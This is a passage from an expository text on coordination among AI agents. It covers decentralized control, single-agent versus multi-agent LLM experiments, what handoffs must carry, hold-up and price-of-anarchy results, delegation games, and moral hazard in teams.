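The first controller's action thus both changes the number and encodes it in a form that survives the noise. The planner did the same when it picked the worse design for small jobs so that the builder could recognize them.

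The linear solution is a trap like SQ. If either controller follows a linear rule, the other's best response is also linear. The best linear pair is therefore a person-by-person optimum, even though its cost is almost six times that of the best known pair. Lu and Li cite work by Mitter and Sahai showing that this ratio can be arbitrarily large for other values of *k* and σ.

Nobody knows the exact minimum for the standard case. Searches by different methods have ended up near 0.167, which suggests that the minimum is not much lower. The proven lower bounds are much weaker. *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (2016) notes that 0.167 is 12.5 times one of them.

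Lu and Li claim to have found exactly when signaling helps. For σ up to ½, the starting number varies so little compared with the noise that linear rules are always best. Above that, linear rules are best only if *k*, which sets the penalty for moving the number, is high enough. At σ = 5, their formula puts the threshold for *k* at about 1.98, nearly ten times the benchmark's 0.2. They searched numerically at 192 settings and found a better nonlinear rule at 39, all where the formula predicts one. They also prove that where nonlinear rules are better, no finite formula built from polynomials, exponentials and logarithms exactly describes the first controller's best rule, although simple rules may perform almost as well. The paper is a recent preprint, so other researchers have had little time to check the proof.

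### The difficulty of planning for several agents

Witsenhausen's problem is still hard with a finite list of options in place of the continuous numbers. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that this discrete version is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly.

Planning over several steps is harder still. Suppose an agent makes five choices between two options and receives one of two possible observations after each of the first four. Its plan has to cover 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations, so it has 2³¹ possible plans, or about 2.1 billion. Two such agents have 2⁶² pairs of plans, more than four quintillion. A single agent can avoid searching through every plan with backward induction, but two agents with different observations can't, because the best choice for one depends on what the other would do in every situation it might be in.

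Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that finding the best plans for two or more agents that share a goal but observe different things, over a limited number of steps, is NEXP-complete. Even checking a proposed solution to a problem in this class can take exponential time, and provably no method can solve all such problems in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size. This limit concerns the worst case, so a particular chain may still be easy to solve, as the planner and the builder are. But designers of larger systems can't count on computing the team optimum, even when every agent has the same goal and reasons perfectly.

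### Why one agent with the full context should do as well

If handoffs lose information and make planning harder, a single agent that keeps everything may be the better choice. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a general argument for this. Let *Y* be the correct answer to a question, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the messages that a group of agents would pass on instead. Because the messages derive from *C*, they can't contain information about *Y* that *C* lacks. The data processing inequality states this formally:

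*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality applies at every later handoff too, so a longer chain can't recover what an earlier handoff lost unless some agent adds information of its own.

The argument also covers errors. An agent with *C* could write the same messages *M* to itself and apply any method of answering from them, so it would make errors as often as an agent that was given *M* and used that method. Its best method is therefore at least as good as the best method based on *M*.

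This proof lets the single agent use any method, however much computing it takes. It therefore says nothing about agents with a limited budget for reasoning, and Tran and Kiela tested that case by experiment. They used two sets of questions that require several facts in combination and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Each system had the same limit on thinking tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while reasoning before its final answer. In the sequential system, a planner split the question into steps, successive workers handled the steps and passed messages forward, and a final agent combined the results. In the debate system, two agents answered separately and criticized each other's answers before a third gave the final one. The average accuracies over all models and questions were:

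| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela set aside the result at 100 tokens because no system could reason usefully within that limit. From 500 tokens upward, the single agent outscores the sequential chain on average, by up to about 4 points. Its lead over debate nearly disappears at the larger budgets. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions, debate scored 47.0 percent at 5,000 tokens and the single agent scored 41.9. The averages therefore support choosing one agent over a chain more strongly than choosing one agent over every kind of group.

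Among the harder questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent was right and the chain wrong on 124, while the reverse happened on 72. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer. The chain considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent, which sometimes helped the chain find an answer that the single agent missed.

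The proof assumes that the single agent makes full use of its context, but language models often don't. If the agent effectively works from a damaged version of *C*, the inequality no longer guarantees that it has more information than a reader of *M*. Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting part of the context for Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30 percent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead. At 70 percent, the sequential system was clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar effect, but adding irrelevant sentences on related topics left the single agent ahead throughout. A chain may therefore help when one agent can't pick the relevant facts out of a corrupted context, though in most of these tests the chain caught up only when the context was heavily damaged.

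### When several agents can add something

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) sets out when communication between agents can help. It starts from a result close to Tran and Kiela's. If the agents' private evidence adds nothing about the answer beyond what they all share, discussion cannot add anything either. This applies to five agents that receive the same prompt. They may still benefit from extra computing, but so would one agent with the same budget.

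The paper names three conditions under which communication could raise accuracy. The agents may hold different pieces of evidence. They may have access to an outside check, such as a set of software tests, that accepts correct changes more reliably than wrong ones. Or they may run on different models whose errors are less closely related. The first condition describes many real chains, in which one agent has read the files and another has spoken to the customer. Tran and Kiela's proof doesn't apply to those chains unless someone can put all the evidence into one context. The proof also doesn't cover an outside check, but a fair comparison must give the single agent the same check.

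The two papers disagree about what the sequential system tested. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes it as one agent refining its work in stages, because each step continues the same line of reasoning. Tran and Kiela's description is more useful for studying handoffs, since each worker passes on messages and not its full reasoning. But most of the evidence against groups in their study comes from the sequential system, and excluding it changes the average difference between group and single-agent accuracy from −0.7 to +0.2 percentage points.

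Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reviewed nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a group beat a single agent that answered once. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single agent answered several times and took the most common answer. Six of the nine studies were skeptical of multi-agent systems, so the count doesn't show how common real gains are in the wider literature.

Agents that each hold part of the evidence need to communicate, but they may do it badly. In one of the paper's experiments, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had to choose among four candidates. Every agent saw four criteria that favored the wrong candidate. Six more criteria favored the right one, but each agent saw only two of them. Voting without discussion was right 7.7 percent of the time. Three rounds of debate raised this to 18.2 percent, still below the 25 percent expected from random choice.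 A single copy with all the evidence was right 92.5 percent of the time and used 777 tokens, compared with more than 23,000 for the debate. All the agents mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6 percent of cases. Debate scored higher, at 24.8 percent, when the agents received messages about unrelated cases instead, so its advantage over voting may owe little to what the agents told each other.

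Using different models also helped little. Combining Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen 2.5 7B made their errors less alike but raised voting accuracy by only 0.3 points. Both are small models from 2024, and stronger ones may share evidence better.

### What a handoff has to carry

An agent can report accurately and still leave out information that another agent needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of one agent that knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another that knows which type arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent correctly estimates a 50 percent chance of a match, whichever type it has seen. Sharing these estimates therefore doesn't help them determine whether the connectors match, though sharing the types would.

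The experiments separate three possible failures: the format may lose information, the sender may pick the wrong facts, and the reader may misuse what it receives. To test the format, agents checked whether a product met an order's requirements. The best combination of their probability estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications themselves, the models got all 60 right. The two Qwen models had reported their probabilities exactly, so the format caused the loss. Probabilities work for other tasks, however. When three agents each had a separate noisy reading of one machine's state, combining their estimates correctly recovered everything the readings implied.

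A sender often can't pick the right facts without knowing what the receiver needs. Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of service decisions and another the error code to look up. Messages were limited to 64 tokens. When the first agent sent as much of the table as would fit, the answer was right in 74 of 100 cases. When the second agent asked for its entry first, all 100 answers were right. Asking became unnecessary when a more compact encoding fitted the whole table into the message. Asking also helps only if the agent includes the error code. Gemma, a smaller model, left it out in 32 of 50 exchanges and gained nothing from the extra turn.

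Sending everything may give the receiving agent too much to work through. Qwen3.5-27B had all the information in a compact table of 1,024 entries but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It got all 25 right when Chu and Shen raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 tokens to 32,768.

If the reader can go back to the original records, a good report also shortens that search. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) studies an orchestrator that receives short reports and can then spend effort checking the sources. Suppose two service providers must work in the same slot, and each has one free slot out of 100, spread over ten days with ten hours each. If both agents report the day and the days agree, the orchestrator may need ten checks to find out whether the hours also agree. If one agent reports the day and the other the hour, only one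 slot can match, and two checks are enough. In both designs, each report is accurate and has ten possible values.

Ao and colleagues also distinguish two sources of error in the final plan. Some error would remain even if the orchestrator used its information perfectly, and any further error comes from using that information badly. More reasoning can reduce only the second kind, since reducing the first requires a better report or another look at the records.

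*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) points out that text may also leave out how uncertain an agent was and which alternatives it considered. The survey covers 18 methods that pass one model's internal numerical state directly to another. These methods can preserve more detail, but people can't read the messages, and the models usually need compatible designs.

In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made the largest measurement of these losses on realistic documents. They took problems from contracts, company filings, medical papers and program code. For each problem, they identified a set of facts that support the right decision only when all of them are known. They then compared three conditions: one model received all the facts, several agents each received one fact, or the same agents had to find their facts in the source documents. In the two team conditions, a coordinator questioned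 the agents one at a time and made the decision.

Across eight models and 12 collections of documents, dividing the facts among agents lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points, and having to find the facts lowered it by another 19.9. The 22.9-point comparison favors the single model, which received the decisive facts already extracted and faced only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once under those conditions. It therefore measures how far the teams fell short of a perfect handoff, which a single agent wouldn't receive in practice either.

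Park and colleagues traced part of the loss to how the agents communicated:

- **Length of messages.** With GPT-5.5 on 53 legal problems, raising the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens increased success from 55.3 to 78.6 percent. A limit of 256 brought no further gain.
- **Narrow questions.** On 59 finance problems with two Qwen models, letting every agent speak in turn beat having a coordinator ask specific questions. The advantage was 17.8 points when each agent had one fact and 31.4 when one agent had most of them. Replacing the questions with a plain invitation to contribute removed the extra disadvantage, which suggests that the coordinator had asked for only part of what the agent knew.
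- **Irrelevant messages.** In one test on tax problems, some agents had long documents but no decisive fact. With their messages included, the final decision was right 21.2 percent of the time. Removing those messages raised this to 68.9 percent. An ideal reader would lose nothing from extra messages because it could ignore them.

A later agent that saw earlier agents' messages could combine facts from several of them, but it could also repeat an earlier mistake. When Park and colleagues added correct combinations of facts to the transcripts, success rose by 5.7 to 17.7 points, depending on the models. Removing repeated mistakes raised success less, by 1.3 to 7.6 points.

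Training on the shared result can improve the handoffs. Park and colleagues trained agents built on a small Qwen model, rewarding them only for the quality of the team's final decision. On 40 new finance problems, the average score rose from 33.5 to 41.1 percent, and the share of problems on which every agent spoke rose from 62.5 to 82.5 percent. In a separate validation test, the old and new models made decisions from each other's conversations. The new model's conversations raised the score by about 7 points whichever model decided, but given the same conversation, the new model decided no better than the old one. The improvement didn't always carry over to new material. After training on one set of contracts, a coordinator learned to question every agent and kept doing so on merger agreements, but its score there rose only from 5.1 to 5.6 percent.

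## Agents with goals of their own

Better handoffs are enough only if the agents want the same outcome. Suppose instead that the planner and the builder work for different companies, and each cares only about what its own company gets. We keep the original joint values but divide each one between the two agents, with the planner's payoff first:

| | Quick work (Q) | Thorough work (T) |
|---|---|---|
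| **Simple design (S)** | 4, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **General design (G)** | −2, 4 | 7, 3 |

A general design takes the planner a lot of work, which is worthwhile only if the builder is thorough. The builder ends up 1 unit worse off doing thorough work than quick work, whichever design it receives.

We solve the choices from last to first, as before. The builder works quickly after either design, because it gets 2 rather than 1 after S and 4 rather than 3 after G. The planner then compares 4 for S with −2 for G and picks S. The chain ends at SQ, with a joint value of 6 instead of 10, even though the builder sees the design and both agents know the whole table. SQ isn't even Pareto efficient, because GT would have given the planner 3 more and the builder 1 more.

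When the agents shared a goal, letting the builder see the design kept them from ending up at SQ. Seeing the design makes no difference here, because the builder prefers quick work whatever the planner does. SQ is also the only Nash equilibrium if the two choose simultaneously.

### The hold-up problem

Economists call this the hold-up problem. One party has to invest first, and the investment pays off only if another party cooperates later. Once the first party has invested, the second can take advantage of it. The first party foresees this and invests too little or not at all. In the example, the general design is the investment.

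Bargaining after the investment may come too late. Suppose the planner has picked G and the builder offers to work thoroughly for a payment. Thorough work would raise the joint value from 2 to 10, so they have 8 to divide. If they split it equally, the planner ends with −2 + 4 = 2 and the builder with 4 + 4 = 8. But the planner would get 4 from S, so if it expects an equal split, it never picks G. It would pick G only if it expected more than three quarters of the 8.

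The builder may have a reason to be thorough if the two expect to work together again. It gains 1 now by rushing a general design, but if the planner responds by picking S on every later job, the builder gets 2 on each of those jobs instead of 3. If each job is followed by another with probability δ, the expected number of later jobs is δ/(1 − δ), so thorough work is worthwhile for the builder when δ is at least one half.

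### Committing first and promising to pay

The chain also reaches GT if the builder commits to a way of working before the planner picks a design. If the builder commits to Q, the planner picks S, and the builder gets 2. If it commits to T, the planner picks G to get 7 rather than 4, and the builder gets 3, so the builder commits to T. With a shared goal, the order of the agents made no difference, but here having the builder go first raises the joint value from 6 to 10. This works only if the builder cannot change its mind. Once the planner has picked G, the builder would gain 1 by switching to quick work, and a planner that expected the switch would pick S.

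If the planner has to go first, it can change the builder's payoffs instead. It could commit to paying the builder 2 for thorough work on a general design, so that GT gives each agent 5. After G, the builder would then choose thorough work, because it gets 5 for that and 4 for quick work. The planner would choose G, because it gets 5 from G and 4 from S, and the chain would end at GT. Any payment between 1 and 3 would work, because the builder needs more than 1 to make up for the extra effort and the planner gains only 3 by moving from SQ to GT.

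If the promise isn't binding, the outcome is again SQ. Once the builder has done the work, the planner would rather keep 7 than pay 2 and have 5. The builder foresees this and would rush a general design, so the planner picks S. Paying in advance doesn't help either, because the builder keeps the money however it does the work.

The payment therefore has to depend on the work, which requires someone who can tell thorough work from quick work. If effort is hidden, a different kind of reward is needed. Each subcontractor in a chain may also add its own mark-up when agents don't know one another's costs.

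### Varian's compensation mechanism

The planner could choose a suitable payment because it knew the table. In 1994, the economist Hal Varian proposed a mechanism for cases where the agents know one another's payoffs but whoever enforces the rules does not.

Suppose the builder can choose any level of thoroughness *x*. That level is worth 2*x* − *x*²/2 to the planner and costs the builder *x*²/2. The joint value is 2*x* − *x*², which is highest at *x* = 1. Without a payment, the builder picks *x* = 0.

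In Varian's mechanism, both agents first announce a price per unit of thoroughness. The planner announces *a*, the price the builder will receive, and the builder announces *b*, the price the planner will pay. The builder also pays a penalty of (*a* − *b*)² if the prices differ. The builder then chooses *x*.

The builder receives *ax* and bears a cost of *x*²/2, so it picks *x* = *a*. Its own announcement doesn't affect what it receives, so it matches the planner's price to avoid the penalty, which makes *b* = *a*. The planner can't change *b*, the price it pays, but it can raise *x* by raising *a*. It does so until another unit is worth *b*, which happens when 2 − *a* = *b*. Both conditions hold only if *a* = *b* = 1. The builder therefore picks *x* = 1, the joint optimum, and receives what the planner pays.

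When the builder has only two ways of working, the mechanism doesn't determine a single price. Once the planner has picked G in the original example, thorough work costs the builder 1 and is worth 9 to the planner. Any common price between 1 and 9 is an equilibrium in which the builder works thoroughly, but the planner prefers G to S only if it expects a price below 3. So if the agents announce prices after the planner has chosen the design, the planner may still avoid G.

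### When agents can offer any payment they like

Varian's rules restrict the payments that agents can offer. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie published a model without such restrictions in 2005. Each agent makes binding offers of payments that depend on what everyone does, and then all the agents act. They found that the outcome may be inefficient even though everyone knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing, because agents use their offers to gain at one another's expense.

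For example, two agents can each test a shared program at a cost of 5. One round of tests is worth 4 to each agent, and two rounds are worth 7 to each. If both test, each ends with 2, for a joint value of 4. If only one tests, it ends with −1 and the other with 4. If neither tests, both get 0. Without payments, neither tests, because each agent does better by not testing, whatever the other does.

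The joint optimum, in which both agents test, can't be an equilibrium, even if each agent promises to pay the other a penalty for not testing. The first agent can do better by not testing and offering the second slightly more than 1 to test. The second accepts because it ends slightly above 0, and the first keeps almost 3. The second can't prevent this with offers of its own, since the first can cancel them by promising to return the money. So the first agent won't settle for less than about 3, and by the same argument neither will the second. Together they would need about 6, but they have only 4 to share when both test.

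### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much value agents can lose by pursuing their own goals. It is the highest possible joint value divided by the joint value of the worst Nash equilibrium. When the aim is to minimize cost, it is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. A price of anarchy of 1 means the agents lose nothing. For a class of games, the price of anarchy is the largest ratio among the games in the class.

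In *The Curse of Simultaneity*, Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012) proposed the sequential price of anarchy, a version for agents that choose in order. It replaces the worst Nash equilibrium with the worst subgame-perfect equilibrium. In *The Quality of Equilibria for Set Packing Games*, De Jong and Uetz (2017) also take the worst case over the order in which the agents choose. By their definition, the planner and builder have a sequential price of anarchy of 10/6, or about 1.67, because the chain ends at SQ when the planner goes first. If the two shared a goal, it would be 1.

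Agents that share costs do much better when they choose one at a time. Suppose ten agents each need a data service. Each can set up a private one for 1 or join a shared one that costs 1.10 in total, split equally among its users. If the agents choose simultaneously, they may all set up private services, because an agent that joined the shared one alone would pay 1.10. Together they would then pay 10, instead of the 1.10 they would pay if they all shared.

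If the agents choose in order, the last one joins the shared service whenever anyone else has, since its share is at most 0.55. The ninth agent knows this, so even if nobody has joined yet, it can join and expect to pay 0.55 instead of 1. The same reasoning applies to every earlier agent, so all ten join and each pays 0.11.

This works only if the agents look ahead. An agent that compared only current prices would set up a private service for 1, and so would every agent after it. Paes Leme and colleagues point out that short-sighted agents can miss a good shared solution even when they choose one at a time.

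They also prove a bound for the general game, with many services and agents that can each use only some of them. Barring ties, the outcome is the same as repeatedly picking the service with the lowest cost per remaining user and assigning it to every remaining agent that can use it. Users of the first service picked pay the lowest price anyone could pay, so none of them gains by leaving. The same argument then applies to the remaining agents.

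To turn this into a bound, let *C* be the lowest possible total cost. When *k* agents still need a service, the services in the cheapest overall solution could supply them all for at most *C*. At least one of those services must therefore cost no more than *C*/*k* per remaining user. Adding this up over all the agents gives a total of at most:

*C*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

For ten agents, the total is at most 2.93*C*, compared with a worst case of 10*C* when they choose simultaneously.

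### When choosing in order makes things worse

The benefit of choosing in order doesn't extend to every kind of game. Paes Leme and colleagues also studied agents that each pick one of two sides. If the agents want to match their neighbors, choosing in order always leads to the best outcome, while choosing simultaneously can be arbitrarily bad. Choosing in order doesn't guarantee the best outcome when agents want to differ from their neighbors.

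Routing gives less encouraging results. In these games, agents pick routes or other resources, and delays on each resource rise in a straight line with the number of users. Van den Bosse, Uetz and Walter (2022), in *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players*, collect the known values for this larger class, called congestion games:

| Game | Choosing simultaneously | Choosing in order |
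|---|---|---|
| Sharing costs, *n* agents | *n* | At most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* |
| Matching neighbors | No limit | 1 |
| Differing from neighbors | 2 | Between 2 and 4 |
| Congestion, 2 agents | 2 | 1.5 |
| Congestion, 3 agents | 2.5 | 2.13 |
| Congestion, 4 agents | 2.5 | 2.65 |

With four agents, choosing in order is already worse than choosing simultaneously. The gap widens when many agents travel through a network between the same two points. The price of anarchy stays below 2.5 if they choose simultaneously, but van den Bosse and colleagues report that it can grow at least in proportion to √*n* if they choose in order.

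These are worst cases, so a particular network may do much better. But they show that adding agents can remove the advantage of choosing in turn, even if every agent sees all earlier choices and predicts all later ones.

An early agent may waste effort to influence a later one. *The Curse of Ties in Congestion Games with Limited Lookahead* (Groenland and Schäfer, 2018) gives the example of two travelers who share one bicycle. The metro takes 6 minutes. The bicycle takes 3 minutes for one rider or 5 for two, followed by a walk of 1 or 2 minutes.

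If the first traveler takes the bicycle, the second needs 6 minutes whether they take the metro or share the bicycle and take the short walk. Suppose the second breaks this tie by sharing the bicycle if the first plans the short walk, and by taking the metro if the first plans the long one. The first then chooses the long walk and arrives after 5 minutes instead of 6. Their travel times add up to 11 minutes, although 10 was possible. This result depends on the tie, because Groenland and Schäfer prove that in simple networks like this one, every subgame-perfect outcome without ties is also a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

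De Jong and Uetz's games are closer to a delegation system in which agents claim jobs from a list. Each job can go to only one agent, and that agent gets the job's full value. The price of anarchy is 2 whether the agents choose simultaneously or in turn, but choosing in turn lowers it to about 1.58 if all agents can do the same sets of jobs. The order matters when their abilities differ. Suppose one agent can do either of two equally valuable jobs but not both, while another can do only the second job. Both jobs get done if the less flexible agent chooses first, but if the more flexible agent does, it may take the second job and leave the other agent with nothing.

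### Selling items one at a time

In a series of auctions, an agent may give up something valuable now to face less competition later. *Limits of Efficiency in Sequential Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Syrgkanis, 2013) describes a seller who auctions two identical items, one after the other, to two buyers. The highest bidder for each item wins it and pays its bid. Buyer A values each item at 9. Buyer B wants only one and values it at 5.

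If A wins the first item, B still wants the second, so A has to pay about 5 for each. It gains 4 + 4 = 8. If A lets B win the first item, B has no use for another, and A gets the second for nothing. It gains 9. A therefore lets B have the first item, and the joint value is 5 + 9 = 14 instead of 18. (Payments to the seller don't change the total.)

Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2011), in *Sequential Auctions and Externalities*, prove that if every buyer wants just one item and buyers don't randomize their bids, the result is worth at least half the optimum. A buyer that doesn't get the item it would have in the best allocation could have outbid the winner, so that item can't be worth more to it than what it did get plus the item's price. Adding this up over all buyers shows that the best total value is at most the actual total plus all the prices. Buyers don't pay more than their items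 are worth to them, so the prices add up to no more than the actual total, and the best total is at most twice the actual one.

If buyers can want several items, the ratio of the optimum to the total value that sequential auctions achieve has no fixed limit. This is true even if buyers' values are submodular, which means that an extra item never adds more value when a buyer already has more items. Simultaneous auctions with such buyers lose at most half the optimum. Feldman and colleagues show that the ratio for sequential auctions can grow in proportion to the number of items or buyers, whichever is smaller, even if every buyer either wants only one item or values each item separately.

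In their construction, two buyers compete for a long list of items, and each also wants a final item that the other doesn't. A third buyer needs only one item and would bid up the prices of the two final items unless it had already won something. The first two buyers therefore give up the items on the long list to make sure the third wins something before the final items are sold. An orchestrator that auctions off resources one at a time could create the same incentive, since its early sales determine who competes in the later ones.

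### Choosing the leader

A Stackelberg game has a leader that commits to a choice and a follower that responds to it. In a game with more levels, each agent follows the agents before it and leads those after it, as in a delegation chain. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games*, ask whether changing the order changes the result. They give an example with these payoffs, with agent 1's first:

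| | Agent 2 picks C | Agent 2 picks D |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks A** | 40, 40 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 picks B** | 80, 0 | 20, 20 |

If agent 1 leads, agent 2 answers A with C and B with D, so agent 1 picks A and each gets 40. If agent 2 leads instead, agent 1 answers either choice with B. Agent 2 then picks D to avoid getting nothing, and each gets 20, so the joint value falls from 80 to 40.

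In this game, agent 1 is tempted to take advantage of a cooperative partner, just as the builder is when the design is general. Both chains do better when the tempted agent goes first, because it then can't react to the other agent's choice.

Liu and colleagues argue that changing the agents' order will normally change the equilibrium. For it to stay the same, the agents' *n* choices would have to satisfy the conditions for each agent's best choice under both orders. That gives 2*n* equations, and such systems usually have no solution. This argument gives a reason to expect a change but doesn't prove one for any particular game. Agents that share a goal and predict one another correctly reach the joint optimum in any order.

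That exception matters for their experiments because the agents shared one reward. Liu and colleagues trained a program to pick the order of the agents that controlled a simulated robot's joints. Across four tests, its average reward was 5 to 31 percent higher than that of HAPPO, which trains agents one after another. Different fixed orders also produced very different rewards. Since the agents had the same goal, these differences reflect how well they learned under each order more than conflicts between their goals.

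### Agents that serve different principals

Even if the planner and the builder were perfectly loyal, each wanting exactly what its own company wants, the chain would still end at SQ. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes this kind of failure from disloyalty. In a delegation game, each of *n* principals has one agent, and only the agents act. They choose simultaneously, so the model doesn't cover an agent that passes work down a chain. Its measures still help explain where a loss comes from.

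Sourbut and colleagues define four of them, each with a maximum of 1:

- **Individual alignment** compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. The calculation shifts and rescales both sets of payoffs to a standard size, then measures how far apart they are. The score is 1 if the preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- **Individual capability** shows how well an agent responds to what the others do. A score of 0.9 means that its payoff is 90 percent of the way from the worst available response to the best.
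- **Collective alignment** compares each agent's preferences with those of an imaginary agent that wants the highest total. Agents with stronger preferences count for more.
- **Collective capability** shows how far the agents get from the worst equilibrium toward the highest total. Communication, binding contracts or shared norms could all raise it.

Their main theorem limits how much the principals can lose. Let *L* be the gap between the highest average payoff the principals could get and the one they do get. Then:

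*L* ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *m*ᵢ(1 − *IA*ᵢ) + *r*[(*w*₀ − *w*ₑ) + (1 − *CC*)(*w*ₘₐₓ − *w*₀)] + *R*

The first term accounts for disloyalty. *IA*ᵢ is the individual alignment of agent *i*, *m*ᵢ is the strength of its principal's preferences, and *K* is a constant that depends on how one measures distance. The bracket accounts for what the agents lose by their own standards. *w*ₘₐₓ is their highest possible average payoff, *w*₀ is the average in their worst Nash equilibrium, and *w*ₑ is their worst average given the actual size of their mistakes. *CC* is collective capability. The factor *r* converts agents' payoffs into principals' payoffs, and *R* corrects for differences in that conversion from one pair to another.

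If the planner and the builder choose simultaneously and each fully shares its company's goal, individual alignment and capability are both 1, so the first term of the bound is 0 and *w*₀ = *w*ₑ. The only equilibrium is SQ, which has an average payoff of 3, while GT has an average of 5. Since the agents only reach SQ, their collective capability is 0. With *r* = 1 and *R* = 0, the bound is 5 − 3 = 2. The companies lose exactly this much on average, all of it because the agents fail to cooperate.

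The loss can be as large as we like. If we raise the planner's payoff for GT from 7 to 1,000, the builder still prefers to rush, and the agents still end at SQ. Sourbut and colleagues prove more generally that the principals may lose almost the entire range of possible value, even when the agents are perfectly loyal and rational and there is only one equilibrium.

Loyal agents that cooperate perfectly can still miss the best joint outcome for their principals. Suppose two principals, A and B, have to agree on one of two plans. The first is worth 10 to A and nothing to B, and the second is worth nothing to A and 4 to B. A's agent scores each plan at one tenth of its value to A, while B's agent uses B's values directly. Both agents rank the plans as their principals do, so their individual alignment is 1. But the agents' scores total 1 for the first plan and 4 for the second. If the agents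 maximize that total, they choose the second plan, and the principals together get 4 instead of 10.

The result is still Pareto efficient for the owners. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this always holds when the agents are loyal and fully capable. Guaranteeing the highest total payoff also requires the same conversion factor between each agent's payoff scale and its owner's. Measuring all the payoffs in money would be one way to do this. Training each agent separately to follow its owner's preferences doesn't ensure a shared factor, because the same preferences fit many different scales.

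Some conflicts remain however well the agents cooperate. In another of the paper's examples, two self-driving cars each get 6 from a fast road and 2 from a scenic one, but each loses 3 if both take the fast road. The best average they can reach is 4, with one car on each road. Each car would get 6 with the fast road to itself, but they can't both have that at once, so an average of 6 is impossible. Low collective alignment allows this kind of gap between the best average the agents can reach and the average if each got its preferred outcome, and more skilled agents couldn't close it.

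Sourbut and colleagues tested the four measures on randomly generated games. They varied one measure at a time while holding the other three at 0.9, and the principals' average payoff rose with each. In games with about ten outcomes, alignment mattered more than capability, probably because agents can coordinate easily when they have few options.

Alignment was also much easier to estimate from observed outcomes than capability. Capability depends on how an agent's result compares with what it could have achieved, and an observer may never see the alternatives. Testing each agent alone doesn't solve this problem, because an agent that does well by itself may still cooperate badly with others.

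## Rewarding hidden effort along a chain

A promised payment brings the planner and the builder to GT only if somebody can tell thorough work from quick work, and often nobody can. The people who pay may see that a program runs without knowing how hard each agent worked on it, so an agent may be tempted to slack. Economists call this moral hazard. When effort is hidden, the payment has to depend on the result. A sharing rule fixes in advance how the agents divide the value of the result, and it satisfies budget balance if the payments always add up to exactly that value. We assume for now that one such rule covers the whole chain and that the agents don't write contracts for one another.

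### Why sharing the result isn't enough

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) made hidden effort in groups a standard problem in economics. Its central theorem is that when agents act simultaneously and their payments depend only on total output, no budget-balanced sharing rule makes the joint optimum a Nash equilibrium.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the assumptions and fills gaps in the original proof. There are at least two agents, and each can choose any level of effort from zero upward. Output rises smoothly with everyone's effort, without increasing returns. The cost of effort also rises smoothly, and each further unit costs at least as much as the one before. Agents care only about their pay minus the cost of their effort. The joint optimum requires some effort from everyone and has a positive joint value. The rule may fine agents as well as pay them.

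Suppose two agents put in efforts *a*₁ and *a*₂. Output is *a*₁ + *a*₂, and each agent's effort costs it *a*²/2. At the joint optimum, both efforts are 1, output is 2, and joint value is 2 − ½ − ½ = 1. If the agents split the output equally, each receives only half of what it adds, so each chooses an effort of ½ and joint value falls to 0.75.

No other balanced rule reaches 1 either. An agent that cuts its effort from 1 to 1 − *ε* saves *ε* − *ε*²/2, so its pay must fall by at least that much to deter it. But output is 2 − *ε* whichever agent slacked, and the rule depends only on output, so each agent's pay must fall by at least that much, for a total of at least 2*ε* − *ε*². Under budget balance, total pay falls by exactly *ε*, which is too little for any *ε* below 1. With *n* agents, small cuts require total pay to fall by about *n* times as much as output.

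In a quicker argument, each agent must receive the whole of the last unit of output, which is impossible because the agents' shares of that unit add up to 1. Border points out that this argument excludes only smooth sharing rules. The longer argument also excludes rules with sudden bonuses.

Giving up budget balance solves the problem. Suppose each agent receives 0.9 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. If one agent works fully, the other gets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for working fully and at most 0 for anything less. However, if one agent does nothing, the other does best by doing nothing too, so there is a second, bad equilibrium. Somebody outside the team has to keep the remaining 0.2, and the whole output if the agents miss the target. Holmstrom saw this as a new role for the principal and a reason why firms whose owners and workers are partly separate may do better than partnerships.

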